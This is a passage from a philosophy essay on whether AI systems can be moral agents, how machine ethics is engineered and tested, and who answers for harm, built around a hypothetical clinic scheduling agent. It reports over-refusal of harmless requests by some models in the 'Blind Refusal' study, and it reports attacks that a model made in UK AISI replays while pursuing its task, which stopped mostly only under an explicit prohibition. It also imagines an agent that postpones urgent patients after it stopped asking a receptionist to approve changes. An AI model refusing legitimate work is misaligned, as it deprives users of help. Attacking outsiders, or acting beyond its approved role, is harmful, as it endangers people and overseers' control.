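On the other theory, mental states are internal representations of things in the world. Language models may lack these because they learn mostly from text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a brilliant octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people using it. They thought it would fail if the person at the other end were in danger and needed help making a weapon out of sticks. David Chalmers has argued that a being without senses could still think about the world. Semler replies that this shows only that a being without senses could think, not that a system trained to predict words does.

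Some of this evidence is now weak. People also find alphabetical order easier than reverse order, and we explain that by practice without denying that they have beliefs. A chatbot that can keep private notes can write down its object before the first question. A language model can often follow a new rule in its instructions after its training is over. Chatbots also routinely answer questions like the one the octopus was supposed to be unable to answer, so that test can't show that they don't understand sticks, although their success doesn't prove that they do.

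The usefulness test can also give a new answer as systems change. UK AISI's researchers explained Claude Mythos 5's attacks by saying it was probably trying to complete its task, which fits its behaviour over many replays. By Semler's own standard, that is some reason to ascribe an aim to it. It was much harder to say what the model believed. So the case for ascribing desires to it may now be stronger than the case for ascribing beliefs, but intentional action in Semler's sense requires both.

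Semler also concludes that AI systems have only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats their failures as evidence against "robust moral competence", and notes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of its own. These failures count more against holding a system accountable than against saying that it can do wrong. A child's moral views are unstable too, and Semler thinks children can act wrongly before they are fully responsible. On Semler's criteria, it is therefore harder now than it was in January 2025 to be confident that no AI system can do wrong, though it is still reasonable to doubt that any deserves blame.

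### Keshet on commitments

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, relies less on what language models get wrong than on how they work. Keshet accepts that people can judge a model's outputs by moral standards. But a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, whereas a person who misjudges the temperature is mistaken, and Keshet thinks a language model is more like the thermometer. The argument runs:

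1. Only a being that can have commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Having commitments requires thoughts that mean something to the being itself, and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. A being with these capacities has the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models lack both capacities, and so lack this kind of free will.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

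Someone who makes a promise can later recognise that they have kept or broken it. A person who knocks over a vase during an epileptic seizure hasn't committed to anything, and nobody blames them. Keshet thinks a model producing output is not like a person making or breaking a promise, because the model never commits itself to what it produces.

The title refers to the way a language model produces text. At each step, it gives every possible next word or part of a word a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the clinic's agent is about to name a day, and gives Tuesday a probability of 0.7 and Friday 0.3. Over many runs, it will say Friday about 30% of the time. Engineers can make the draw less random by lowering a setting called the temperature. Halving it squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1:

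P(Tuesday) = 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.84

Keshet is right that the randomness in a model's word selection isn't choice, since an engineer can adjust it without giving the model free will or taking it away. But a defender of machine agency doesn't need the randomness and could make the same arguments about a model that always produced the most likely word.

Keshet also states that sampling plays no part in training and is "applied only at inference", when people use the finished model. This is true of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, but not of reinforcement learning, which developers now commonly use afterwards. During reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Semler's thesis mentions that ChatGPT went through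 this stage, and *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the reasoning behind AI agents' moral decisions.

The mistake matters because Keshet infers from the training objective that a model's competence comes only from patterns in language. In reinforcement learning, the score can depend on whether a program runs or a sum is right. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that this can connect a model's words to the world, since an answer can then fail because it is false, not just because it is unlikely. Semler doubts that it does. Even if the words were connected to the world in this way, the model might not regard its answers as its own. For example, AlphaZero learned from millions of its own moves, but few people think it feels bound by them.

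A bigger problem is Keshet's inference that a model which reasons in writing before answering isn't weighing reasons, because it is still producing words by statistical patterns. Millière and Cameron Buckner call a similar mistake the "redescription fallacy". A piano can produce harmony even though it consists of hammers hitting strings, and a brain can think even though it consists of firing cells. If the clinic's agent moves a patient up the list when it reads that she has chest pain, and wouldn't have done so for a sore toe, it is responding to something that is in fact a reason. Keshet can say that the agent doesn't recognise the chest pain *as* a reason. That may be true, but it needs evidence beyond the fact that the agent predicts words.

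Keshet's answers to objections have similar gaps. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role inside a system. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Functionalists can agree, because they care about what happens between input and output. Keshet also replies that no functional organisation is enough without meaning and ownership, but functionalists deny this.

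Compatibilists think an action can be free even if it was determined, as long as it comes from a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this, but says that language models fail the test because statistical correlations govern what they do. A compatibilist should ask whether those correlations themselves form a process that responds to reasons. Researchers can investigate this by changing the reasons a model is given and observing how its behavior changes.

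Keshet is most persuasive on commitments over time. A model may output a statement that people ought to keep their promises and later a defense of breaking one, without treating either as binding. A human debater does this too, but usually holds views outside the debate. A chatbot without a record of earlier conversations has no information about what it promised yesterday. With such a record, it might keep the promise, and it would then be harder to say what it lacked.

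### The case for machine moral agency

Some defences of machine moral agency are older than chatbots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dennett suggested in 1997 that a computer could be morally responsible if it had beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. He thought HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would qualify, but no computer of the time did. John Sullins proposed in 2006 that a robot nurse would be a full moral agent if it could do a human nurse's job and understood its duties. Today's models can discuss their own aims and duties, but what they say is unreliable evidence that they have those aims or understand those duties.

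In a more recent defence, Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, a weaker kind of responsibility, because their behaviour can show the quality of their will. They draw on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, but Véliz quotes Arpaly in support of the opposite conclusion. In the passage she quotes, good will is responsiveness to moral reasons, and a lack of good will includes indifference to them. Véliz infers that algorithms can have neither good nor ill will because they don't feel, but the definition doesn't mention feeling. If the clinic's agent would fill a doctor's diary even when this would kill a patient, it seems to show indifference in this sense. But an avalanche is also unmoved by moral reasons, so the defence works only if the agent has something like desires and its indifference is a defect in them.

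Menges and Altehenger (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that blame can still serve several valuable functions when people direct it at AI systems, which gives us some reason to blame these systems. They treat whether the systems can be blameworthy as a further question.

In an informal defence, *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, timfduffy combines both approaches, arguing that language models already act with some sense of moral responsibility and that telling them they are moral agents could lead them to make better choices. On this view, a model that was poorly trained or tricked by a user would be less accountable, just as some people are less accountable because of their genes or upbringing. Researchers could test whether such messages improve a model's behaviour, but an improvement might only mean that the messages are good instructions,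 not that the model is morally responsible.

*Can AI systems have free will?* takes a more gradual view, treating free will as a descriptive notion that explains behaviour without mentioning morality. On this view, animals can have free will without being moral agents, because they largely can't think about morality. Keshet, by contrast, defines free will by the capacities needed for responsibility, so a system can't have one without the other. The gradual view seems more useful for studying machines, since researchers could find that a system has free will and then examine its moral thinking separately.

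None of these defences shows that any current AI system is fully accountable. The argument from quality of will comes closest to showing that conduct could be morally attributable to a machine, but it does not settle whether punishing the machine would be fair.

### Which practices should include machines?

Behdadi and Munthe think this debate has become unproductive. Many participants disagree less than they think because they use "moral agent" in different senses. Most of the capacities said to require consciousness, such as rationality and moral competence, can be understood as dispositions, which a machine might have. Behdadi and Munthe would therefore rather discuss which human practices should include machines.

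This would give the clinic several smaller questions in place of one large one: whether patients should be able to demand an explanation from the agent itself, whether its apology should count for anything, and whether a record of its bad decisions should follow it to its next job, as it would follow a doctor. The clinic could sensibly say yes to the explanation and the record, and no to the apology.

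Véliz finds Behdadi and Munthe's proposal unsatisfying. She says we ask whether machines are moral agents because the answer affects whom to sue and punish. But they could reply that this is why we should discuss suing and punishing directly.

The old questions don't entirely go away, though. We still need to know something about a machine's understanding, because an apology is worth less if the machine has no idea what it is apologising for. But each practice can now have its own standard. Behdadi and Munthe also describe what they call the demarcation problem. A standard strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may exclude some people who belong in it, and loosening it to include them all may let in machines that don't belong. They don't claim to know how serious this is. It seems less serious for explanations than for blame, because including one machine too many in the practice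 of giving explanations does little harm.

*Asymmetric Communication* goes further, treating a system's capacities as secondary to the standing people give it. Joanna Bryson likewise defines a moral agent as something a society deems responsible, and sees no good reason to build machines that would compete with us for that status. This explains how a machine could gain the status of a moral agent, but people can confer status foolishly, as medieval courts did when they put pigs on trial, and conferring it does not give the recipient the ability to understand the charges.

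### If machines turn out to be moral agents

If the clinic discovered that its scheduling agent meets every condition on Semler's list, the queue would still be unfair to people who depend on buses, for the same reasons as before. We could still check the appointment log to see whether an urgent patient waited too long. We can judge a doctor's waiting list in the same ways, even though the doctor is a moral agent. So the discovery wouldn't refute the conceptual version of the claim, which is only about what such judgements presuppose.

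Other judgements would change. "The agent acted wrongly" could now be true in Semler's strict sense, so anyone who said it would need to clarify whether they meant that or only that the agent had failed. "It ought to have put urgent patients first" could be a demand on the agent as well as a description of how things should have gone. Blaming it might be fair, unless it had an excuse, such as a referral letter that left out the chest pain. If the agent had these capacities all along, some people who blamed it last year were right, even if they lacked good evidence at the time.

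The clinic might also need a better reason to delete the AI system, because deletion could wrong an agent that was a moral patient too. An agent that felt nothing might not be a moral patient, if only beings with experiences can be wronged.

AI agents would no longer be good examples of things people can criticise morally without treating them as moral agents. Brey's computer network, which gives some users extra bandwidth at random, would still be a good example.

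## Whether machines need moral capacities of their own

The clinic has patients to see next week. It must stop its scheduling agent from leaving urgent ones without care, even if philosophers still disagree about whether the agent is a moral agent. According to the practical version of the claim, good engineering and supervision can do this without giving the agent a morality of its own. How plausible that is depends on what "a morality of its own" includes.

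### Moor's four grades

James Moor distinguished four grades of ethical machine. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use helps or harms people, even a watch that reminds its owner of appointments. An implicit ethical agent has a design that reflects a moral concern, such as an alarm that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to calculate what to do, roughly as a chess program represents the board and calculates a move. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as ordinary adults do.

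| Grade | The clinic's agent at this grade |
|---|---|
| Ethical-impact | It fills the diary, and some people wait longer as a result |
| Implicit | It can't postpone a patient with an urgent referral, because its supplier has locked those appointments |
| Explicit | It weighs the likely harm of a delay to one patient against the harm to others, including in cases nobody listed |
| Full | It understands what a delay would do to the patient, and it could answer for causing one |

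The grades describe how a machine arrives at its conduct, not how good the conduct is. An implicit agent with a well-chosen lock could easily treat patients better than an explicit agent that weighs their interests badly. One can also object to calling the lower grades "ethical", since a cash machine that pays out the right amount is reliable rather than honest.

The practical version is compatible with the first two grades, which require no moral capacities in the machine, and on this version nobody has to build the fourth. Most of the argument is about the third grade, the explicit ethical agent, which has an artificial conscience in the weak sense because it can check its conduct against moral standards.

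Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen placed machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations, instead of a single ladder. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy but little sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, has the reverse. By these measures, the clinic's agent became more worrying when it stopped asking the receptionist to approve each change, because its autonomy increased but its sensitivity did not.

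### Engineering a conscience

The simplest artificial conscience is a check between a system's plans and its actions. It takes a proposed action and some facts about the situation, then either allows the action or blocks it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" of this type to stop military robots from making attacks that would break the laws of war. At the clinic, a check might block any change that would leave an urgent patient waiting more than two days.

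A check is easy to inspect, but it works only if its information is correct. If a doctor's letter describes chest pain and nobody ticks the box for "urgent", the check will let the agent postpone the patient. A check can also do harm in a situation its designers didn't foresee. A car that won't start when it detects alcohol will keep many drunk drivers off the road, but it will also strand a woman who has had two glasses of wine and is running from a violent partner. The manufacturer could add an override button, but drunk drivers would use it too.

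Some moral rules can't be handled this way at all. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, gives the example of proportionality in war, which requires judging whether an attack's military advantage justifies the likely casualties. That judgement depends heavily on context, so a programmer can't reduce it to a list of forbidden targets.

A second kind of conscience predicts the results of each available action and ranks them. In 2007 Susan and Michael Anderson described a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. Someone enters when the dose is due, how much harm or benefit is at stake, and how many hours it would take for the harm to happen or the benefit to disappear. The program then calculates how far each option satisfies or violates its duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's choice. Based on this, it reminds the patient again, accepts a refusal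 or contacts the person overseeing the treatment. The Andersons set the priorities among these duties by having a program learn from cases on which ethicists agreed.

Such a ranking depends on the forecasts as well as the priorities. Suppose two patients need the only free appointment on Tuesday. The module estimates a 2% chance that waiting would seriously harm the first and a 3% chance for the second, so it gives the appointment to the second. If each estimate could be wrong by a percentage point, the first patient might actually be at greater risk. Frequent updates cause another problem, which Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, calls "dithering". A system with conflicting goals can switch between them so often that it makes little progress on either. If every new blood test reverses the ranking, the module will keep reassigning the appointment and neither patient will see a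 doctor.

A third method, available to developers of language models, is to train the model on stated values. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", people write down principles, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using them, and further training on many examples makes answers like the improved ones more likely. This gives the model a disposition to respond in certain ways, even in situations the document doesn't mention.

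Nobody can inspect this disposition in the finished model the way they could read a written rule. List describes the resulting trade-off in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Programmed constraints are easier to verify in advance, but moral norms are extremely difficult to codify. Training on examples may come closer to human moral judgement, but it makes the system's reliability harder to establish beforehand. Examples also carry the faults of the people who supplied them. Sparrow warns against treating majority opinion as the standard, since the history of slavery shows that most people can be wrong about what is ethical.

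### Is safety enough?

The usual argument for moral machines is that machines acting without supervision will meet morally important situations that nobody has given them instructions for. Wallach and Allen, the Andersons, and Formosa and Ryan all make some version of this argument. List imagines a car that can avoid a child only by swerving and damaging the mirror of a parked vehicle. A programmer could cover that case, but not every combination of children, vehicles and passengers that a car might encounter. List concludes that the car must be able to assess situations for itself and reach reasonable moral decisions.

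Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins replied in 2019 that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. A therapy dog works among sick and frightened people, but nobody asks it to decide on their care. The software Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and passes its findings to a human operator, who makes the decision. The clinic could likewise let its agent propose changes for a receptionist to approve.

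Formosa and Ryan agreed that most machines don't need moral capacities but argued that some do. A driverless car may have to brake before a human supervisor could react. Critics answer that the need for a moral machine was never inevitable, because people chose to put the car on the road. That is true, but it only makes the need conditional on that choice. A city that has decided to have driverless taxis still has to determine what they should do when a child runs into the road.

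Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argued that if the aim is to prevent harm, engineers should build safer machines, not machines that reason morally. The best reply is that people care about more than safety. Consider a robot that looks after an old man who asks for another glass of wine every evening. The safest robot would refuse, and it would probably also film him in the bath. People differ in how much risk they will accept for privacy or pleasure, so a decent carer has to find out what this man thinks. The designers could let him choose settings from a menu, which would respect his wishes without requiring the robot to reason morally. But a menu won't cover unusual situations, such as an evening when he has just had terrible news and asks for the whole bottle.

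Supporters of moral machines also hope that the public will trust these machines. Critics object that trust differs from reliance. We feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but only disappointed when a lift breaks down. This distinction seems right, but passengers in a driverless taxi can manage quite well with justified reliance.

### The charge that simulated ethics misleads

Bryson objects to moral machines because people control when and how they create a robot, so assigning it responsibility for actions they designed it to perform would mean disavowing their own. If someone's dog or car kills a child, the owner can be guilty of negligence or manslaughter, though not murder, and Bryson asks why a robot should be different. Bryson also holds that surprising behaviour from a complex system doesn't excuse its designers, because they have a duty to watch for it.

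One can accept all this and still build an explicit ethical agent, as the Andersons would. Bryson does not doubt that engineers can program machines to recognise socially acceptable actions and use that information when choosing what to do. The objection is therefore to transferring responsibility to a machine. A supplier could give the clinic's agent a conscience in the weak sense and remain responsible for everything it does.

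Sparrow's objection is more fundamental because it concerns what ethics is. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that accurately predicts what a panel of experts would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

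Adam seems to have gone badly wrong, even if the app's advice was good. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about a noisy engine. Neither has done anything shallow. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that anyone competent could solve Brian's or Charles's problem for them, but a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be about his own decision, not the app's.

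Sparrow also argues that moral advice gets part of its weight from the adviser's life. A sentence that is profound when a wise person says it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Machines have no lives that could show they understand what is at stake, and no faces or bodies that would let us tell real remorse from pretence. Sparrow concludes that they could offer at best a "shallow simulacrum of ethics".

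The requirement of a face and body seems too strong, since we can believe in the remorse of someone we know only from letters. Sparrow could answer that we believe the letters because we assume their writer has a human life, which would make the life more important than the face. Sparrow's objection is stronger against machines that offer moral guidance than against machines that only have to behave decently. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and can convey more or less respect for people. The clinic's patients mostly want a fair queue, and the agent can provide one without facing a dilemma of its own. But if the clinic advertised the agent as "compassionate", Sparrow would have good grounds to object.

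### What developers write down

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the thinking behind the Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. They should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very large scale.

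This is close to the practical version of the claim, since the model's job is mostly to follow legitimate instructions within limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a company policy as well as a statement of ethics. Its three aims include preventing serious harm to other people and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm.

OpenAI gave judgement a larger role when it revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first, and the company still sets firm boundaries. But it removed much of the detailed style advice because it expects more capable models to need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

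In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar says that Anthropic's approach relies more on character. Anthropic replaced an early constitution for its Claude models, which Lazar calls eclectic and "a bit silly", with a much longer text known as the "soul document". Lazar suspects that this helped Anthropic's coding agent succeed, because people could trust it with many different tasks, but the agent may have succeeded mainly because it was good at programming.

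Lazar argues more generally that AI agents need "normative competence", the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. Agents that can use almost any software will face far too many situations for anyone to write a rule for each. Any set of rules will need interpretation, and having a person review every step would give up most of the benefit of using agents. Lazar points out that the external controls many engineers hope to rely on instead, such as filters that block harmful requests, still require moral judgement, because a filter must itself judge what is harmful.

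This is a strong argument that moral judgement has to happen somewhere, but it doesn't show that it has to happen inside the agent. The clinic could have a second program review the agent's proposals and send the doubtful ones to a nurse. The combined system would then have moral competence that the scheduling agent lacks, though the second program might have to be an explicit ethical agent.

Obeying rules also has moral drawbacks. In "Blind Refusal", Lazar and two colleagues asked models for help getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, in cases where helping would hurt nobody. They also included requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while xAI's Grok tended to help with both. Claude and Google's Gemini were better at telling the two apart. Lazar thinks the Model Spec, as it stood before the October revision, probably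 explains the behaviour of OpenAI's models.

Training on values doesn't make external controls unnecessary. In UK AISI's replays, it took an explicit prohibition to stop most of Claude Mythos 5's attacks, and disconnecting the model from the internet would have protected outsiders from all of them. But the reasons Claude Opus 5.5 gave for holding back in similar exercises are some evidence that trained values can help where nobody has specifically prohibited an action.

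### Testing moral competence

Researchers need a measure of moral competence to find out whether such training works, but most have looked only at models' verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the ethics of language models and found too little attention to the reasoning behind the answers. Julia Haas and colleagues try to correct this in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of one co-author's university, the paper's central distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

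The roadmap gives several reasons why good answers may not show competence. One is the "facsimile problem", which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarises as the possibility that a model is reproducing patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend unfamiliar questions, including a complicated one about artificial insemination. Models can also be brittle, and researchers have found some that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Moral considerations also interact with context. Deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine before a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

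The last point suggests a simple test. An evaluator makes relevant and irrelevant changes to a case and calculates two proportions:

sensitivity = relevant changes that alter the decision ÷ all relevant changes

stability = irrelevant changes that leave the decision alone ÷ all irrelevant changes

Suppose the clinic tries 20 relevant changes and 20 irrelevant ones. A relevant change, such as replacing a sore toe with chest pain, must be big enough to call for a different decision. Replacing one surname with another is irrelevant. An agent that books only by referral date scores 0 for sensitivity and 1 for stability, while an agent that reacts to every change scores 1 for sensitivity and 0 for stability. A competent agent should score close to 1 on both.

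Somebody must first decide which changes are relevant. The clinic's agent treated missed appointments as a reason to make people wait, and some managers would agree. Haas and colleagues call a broader version of this the problem of pluralism, since moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. They suggest that evaluators may eventually need tests designed for particular cultures. Lazar instead asks whether an answer is reasonable, meaning its reasoning is good and its conclusion falls within a socially acceptable range.

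Models' results have improved quickly, but they depend on the test. Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues criticised earlier studies for relying on prepackaged moral scenarios, which already pick out much of what matters for the model. In their own 2025 experiment, with twelve cases, human judges who didn't know which answers came from machines rated the models' answers at least as highly as people's. The models' answers compared less well with people's when the researchers added irrelevant detail. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* likewise reports that several models did worse when the relevant facts were harder to find. In a later test with 1,000 cases, Lazar's team found that irrelevant detail hardly affected capable models, though Lazar admits that the test may have been too easy to distinguish between good models.

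*MOREBENCH* (2025) examines how models reach their decisions as well as what they decide. Philosophers wrote detailed scoring criteria for 1,000 moral cases, and by Lazar's account the best models satisfied about 60% to 70% of them, weighted by importance. Lazar's team objected that nobody knew how well a human would do. When the team asked models to write scoring criteria, as the philosophers had, the models' scores rose as high as 89%. The team also found the human criteria more ambiguous than the models', and removing the ambiguities improved the models' original scores. These results weaken the case that models reason badly but don't settle it, because a clear criterion can still leave out something important.

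Models have more trouble with coherence across cases. Lazar's team took 100 statements and wrote each in seven versions, from the least to the most desirable. If a model ranks the versions in that order, its preference for the statement over a fixed alternative should never weaken as the statement improves. Each model compared every version with each of 30 alternatives 20 times, for a total of 420,000 choices. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, and a model without the later stages of training scored 10%. Lazar is nonetheless confident that today's AI systems can reason well about individual cases. Joshua May, a co-author of the roadmap, doesn't believe they have moral competence yet.

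Part of this disagreement comes from the word "competence". Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, being disposed to act on them. Most of the tests measure analytical competence. As Mythos 5 showed, a model can give good answers about harm and still cause it, so the clinic could learn little from a high score on written cases about how its agent will behave at the end of a long day of bookings.

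Researchers can train and measure moral competence in an AI system without treating it as a moral agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* defines competence separately from agency, as the capacity to identify and evaluate moral considerations and produce suitable judgements. Testing the clinic's agent for sensitivity and stability does not require assuming that it has obligations or deserves praise for passing.

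The line between judging an AI system morally and treating it as a moral agent becomes less clear as the standard rises. An agent with full normative competence, in Lazar's sense, would recognise, understand and act on reasons. That covers much of what Semler requires of a responsible moral agent, although a behavioural test can't establish that the agent has mental states. Someone who only wants to build a dependable scheduler, and succeeds extremely well, may therefore produce evidence that the system is a moral agent.

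### Licences for autonomous systems

List proposes that autonomous AI be used in high-stakes settings only if it has something like moral agency. The proposal comes from an analogy with corporations, which List thinks can be agents in their own right. A well-organised company can judge right and wrong through its procedures, for instance through an ethics committee, and can change its conduct in response to criticism. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't do the same.

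List argues that an entity is fit to be held responsible only if it can make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them, has the information those judgements require, and has control over what it does. Regulators would license an autonomous system for high-stakes use only if it met these conditions or if legal representatives took on full responsibility for it. Either arrangement might need financial backing from assets or insurance. Where a machine can't realistically meet the conditions, List suggests making owners or operators liable even if they did nothing wrong. List also supports an "ethical black box", which would record a system's inputs and internal states so that investigators could reconstruct its decisions after an accident.

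The proposal doesn't strictly require moral machines, because a human or company can take on the responsibility. It still demands more than the practical version, since List wants society to consider whether systems without even "a modicum of moral agency" should make high-stakes decisions at all. This extra caution is sensible because insurance might compensate the family of a patient who died waiting, but it wouldn't have moved the patient up the queue.

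The other route to a licence is risky with present technology. List wants responsible machines to be able to justify their actions in terms of moral reasons, but chatbots can already produce fluent justifications for almost anything. A regulator would have to check whether the stated reasons affect what the system does. Otherwise, a company could get a licence by training its system to give convincing justifications that have no bearing on how it acts.

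### Delegating moral decisions

Semler argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to present AI systems even if their outputs are reliable and accurate, whereas most of this debate assumes that moral machines are worth having if they behave well. Semler's reason is that these systems lack the capacity for intentional action, so delegation turns what should be a moral action into a mere behaviour. For example, a judge who sends someone to prison has considered the case and acted, but if a program issues the same sentence, then on Semler's view nobody has performed the action that the situation called for.

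Better training wouldn't answer this objection, because it applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes. It might not apply to a machine that was a genuine moral agent, but Semler thinks even such a machine would be unsuited to certain roles in the moral community if it had no conscious experience.

The argument is persuasive for criminal sentences and for Adam's decision about his father, but less so for a waiting list. When a hospital adopts a points system for allocating kidneys, people make the moral decision by choosing the points, and a computer can then add them up without replacing anyone's moral action. The clinic could say the same about a rule that urgent patients come first, but not about cases its rules don't cover, where the agent has to find its own answer. Wallach, Allen and the Andersons want moral machines for exactly those cases.

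Even there, the harm from keeping the decision human matters. Suppose the agent overlooks one urgent patient in 1,000 and an overworked receptionist overlooks five. Over 10,000 urgent referrals, using the receptionist instead of the agent would leave 40 more people without the care they need. Someone who accepts Semler's argument could reply that the clinic should hire a second receptionist. If it can't afford one, most patients would probably choose the agent.

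## Who answers for harm when the machine cannot

Suppose everybody at the clinic agrees that blaming the scheduling agent makes no sense. The two patients who missed urgent care may still want somebody to answer for it. But the managers never told the agent to postpone urgent patients, the supplier points out that the agent learned to do this from the clinic's own records, and nobody asked the receptionist to check the list. If all this is true, it seems that nobody has to answer for a serious harm.

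### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no human seems fairly responsible and the machine cannot be. The classic argument for it starts from conditions that most accounts of responsibility share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it, could have known what their actions might lead to, and acted freely. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

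1. The maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. Nobody can predict, even in principle, how a machine that learns for itself will behave.
3. So neither the maker nor the operator is responsible for what such a machine does.

Society could stop using these machines, but *The responsibility gap* calls this unrealistic. The alternative is to live with a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas of it can't close.

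At the clinic, the supplier and the managers each lack some control and some foresight. The supplier designed the agent but wasn't there when it learned to count missed appointments against people, and had never heard of these two patients. The managers could have switched the agent off at any time, but they couldn't see what it had learned, and a pattern showed up in the waiting times only after the two patients had waited.

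Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon attacks people who are trying to surrender, its programmers can reply that they warned the army it might choose unexpected targets, and the officer who sent it can reply that he didn't choose this one. Sparrow also rules out holding the weapon responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.

Responsibility gaps are easy to confuse with the older problem of many hands. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims about reliability, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports among the causes. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she missed the warning of an overdose. Investigators found it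 hard to blame any single person, but many people could have acted differently. The Therac-25's software did not learn, so Matthias's argument doesn't apply to it. Many failures of AI systems probably resemble this case, with several people each partly at fault.

Matthias's second premise also becomes less plausible as people gain experience with a technology. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, which spread much faster than expected and escaped his control. Worms were so new that the information scientist Batya Friedman could reasonably ask whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept that excuse today. Similarly, the first supplier of a scheduling agent might not expect it to push back people with poor attendance, but later suppliers should.

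### Deploying, supervising and promising

One reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for deciding to use an unpredictable machine. A driver who shuts her eyes on a busy street can't predict whom she will hit, and that unpredictability makes her conduct worse. Likewise, the clinic's managers are responsible if they knew that the agent might make serious mistakes and that they had a safer way to fill the diary, even if they didn't foresee which patient would miss care.

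People can also be responsible for supervising a machine, though supervision often works badly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The crews of two nearby warships had identified the airliner correctly, but their captains didn't object because they assumed that the Vincennes's crew, with a more sophisticated defence system, knew something they did not.

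A supervisor can also become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. If the clinic gives its receptionist an hour each morning to approve 400 changes, she has nine seconds for each. Her signature would make her easy to blame for a mistake, but that would be unfair because she has too little time to check the changes properly.

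Third, someone could take on responsibility in advance. Before the agent starts work, the clinic's medical director could promise to investigate every missed urgent case, explain it to the patient, pay compensation and suspend the agent if necessary. List's licensing proposal would require this kind of commitment for the use of some autonomous systems.

Matthias could answer that a director who keeps this promise still doesn't deserve blame, so the gap remains. I think this is right about blame, but much less troubling than it sounds. Even without AI, hospital patients sometimes die although everybody did their job well. It would be far worse if nobody had to explain the death, compensate the family or try to prevent similar deaths, and a promise made in advance can cover all three duties.

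### Risky agents without intentions

Under many laws, liability depends on what somebody intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that companies could escape these laws by having AI programs do work that people used to do. They propose treating the programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions, and holding the people behind them to objective standards, which measure conduct against a benchmark regardless of what anyone was thinking.

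The law already has two ways of doing this. Courts can ascribe an intention to somebody. In tort law, which deals with civil wrongs such as negligence, people who act knowing that an injury is substantially certain to result count as having intended it. Courts can instead judge whether someone behaved as a reasonable person would.

Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires a human to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use a program would have to take reasonable care. If the law already sets a stricter standard for humans, as it does for people who manage other people's money, a company couldn't lower that standard by giving the job to software.

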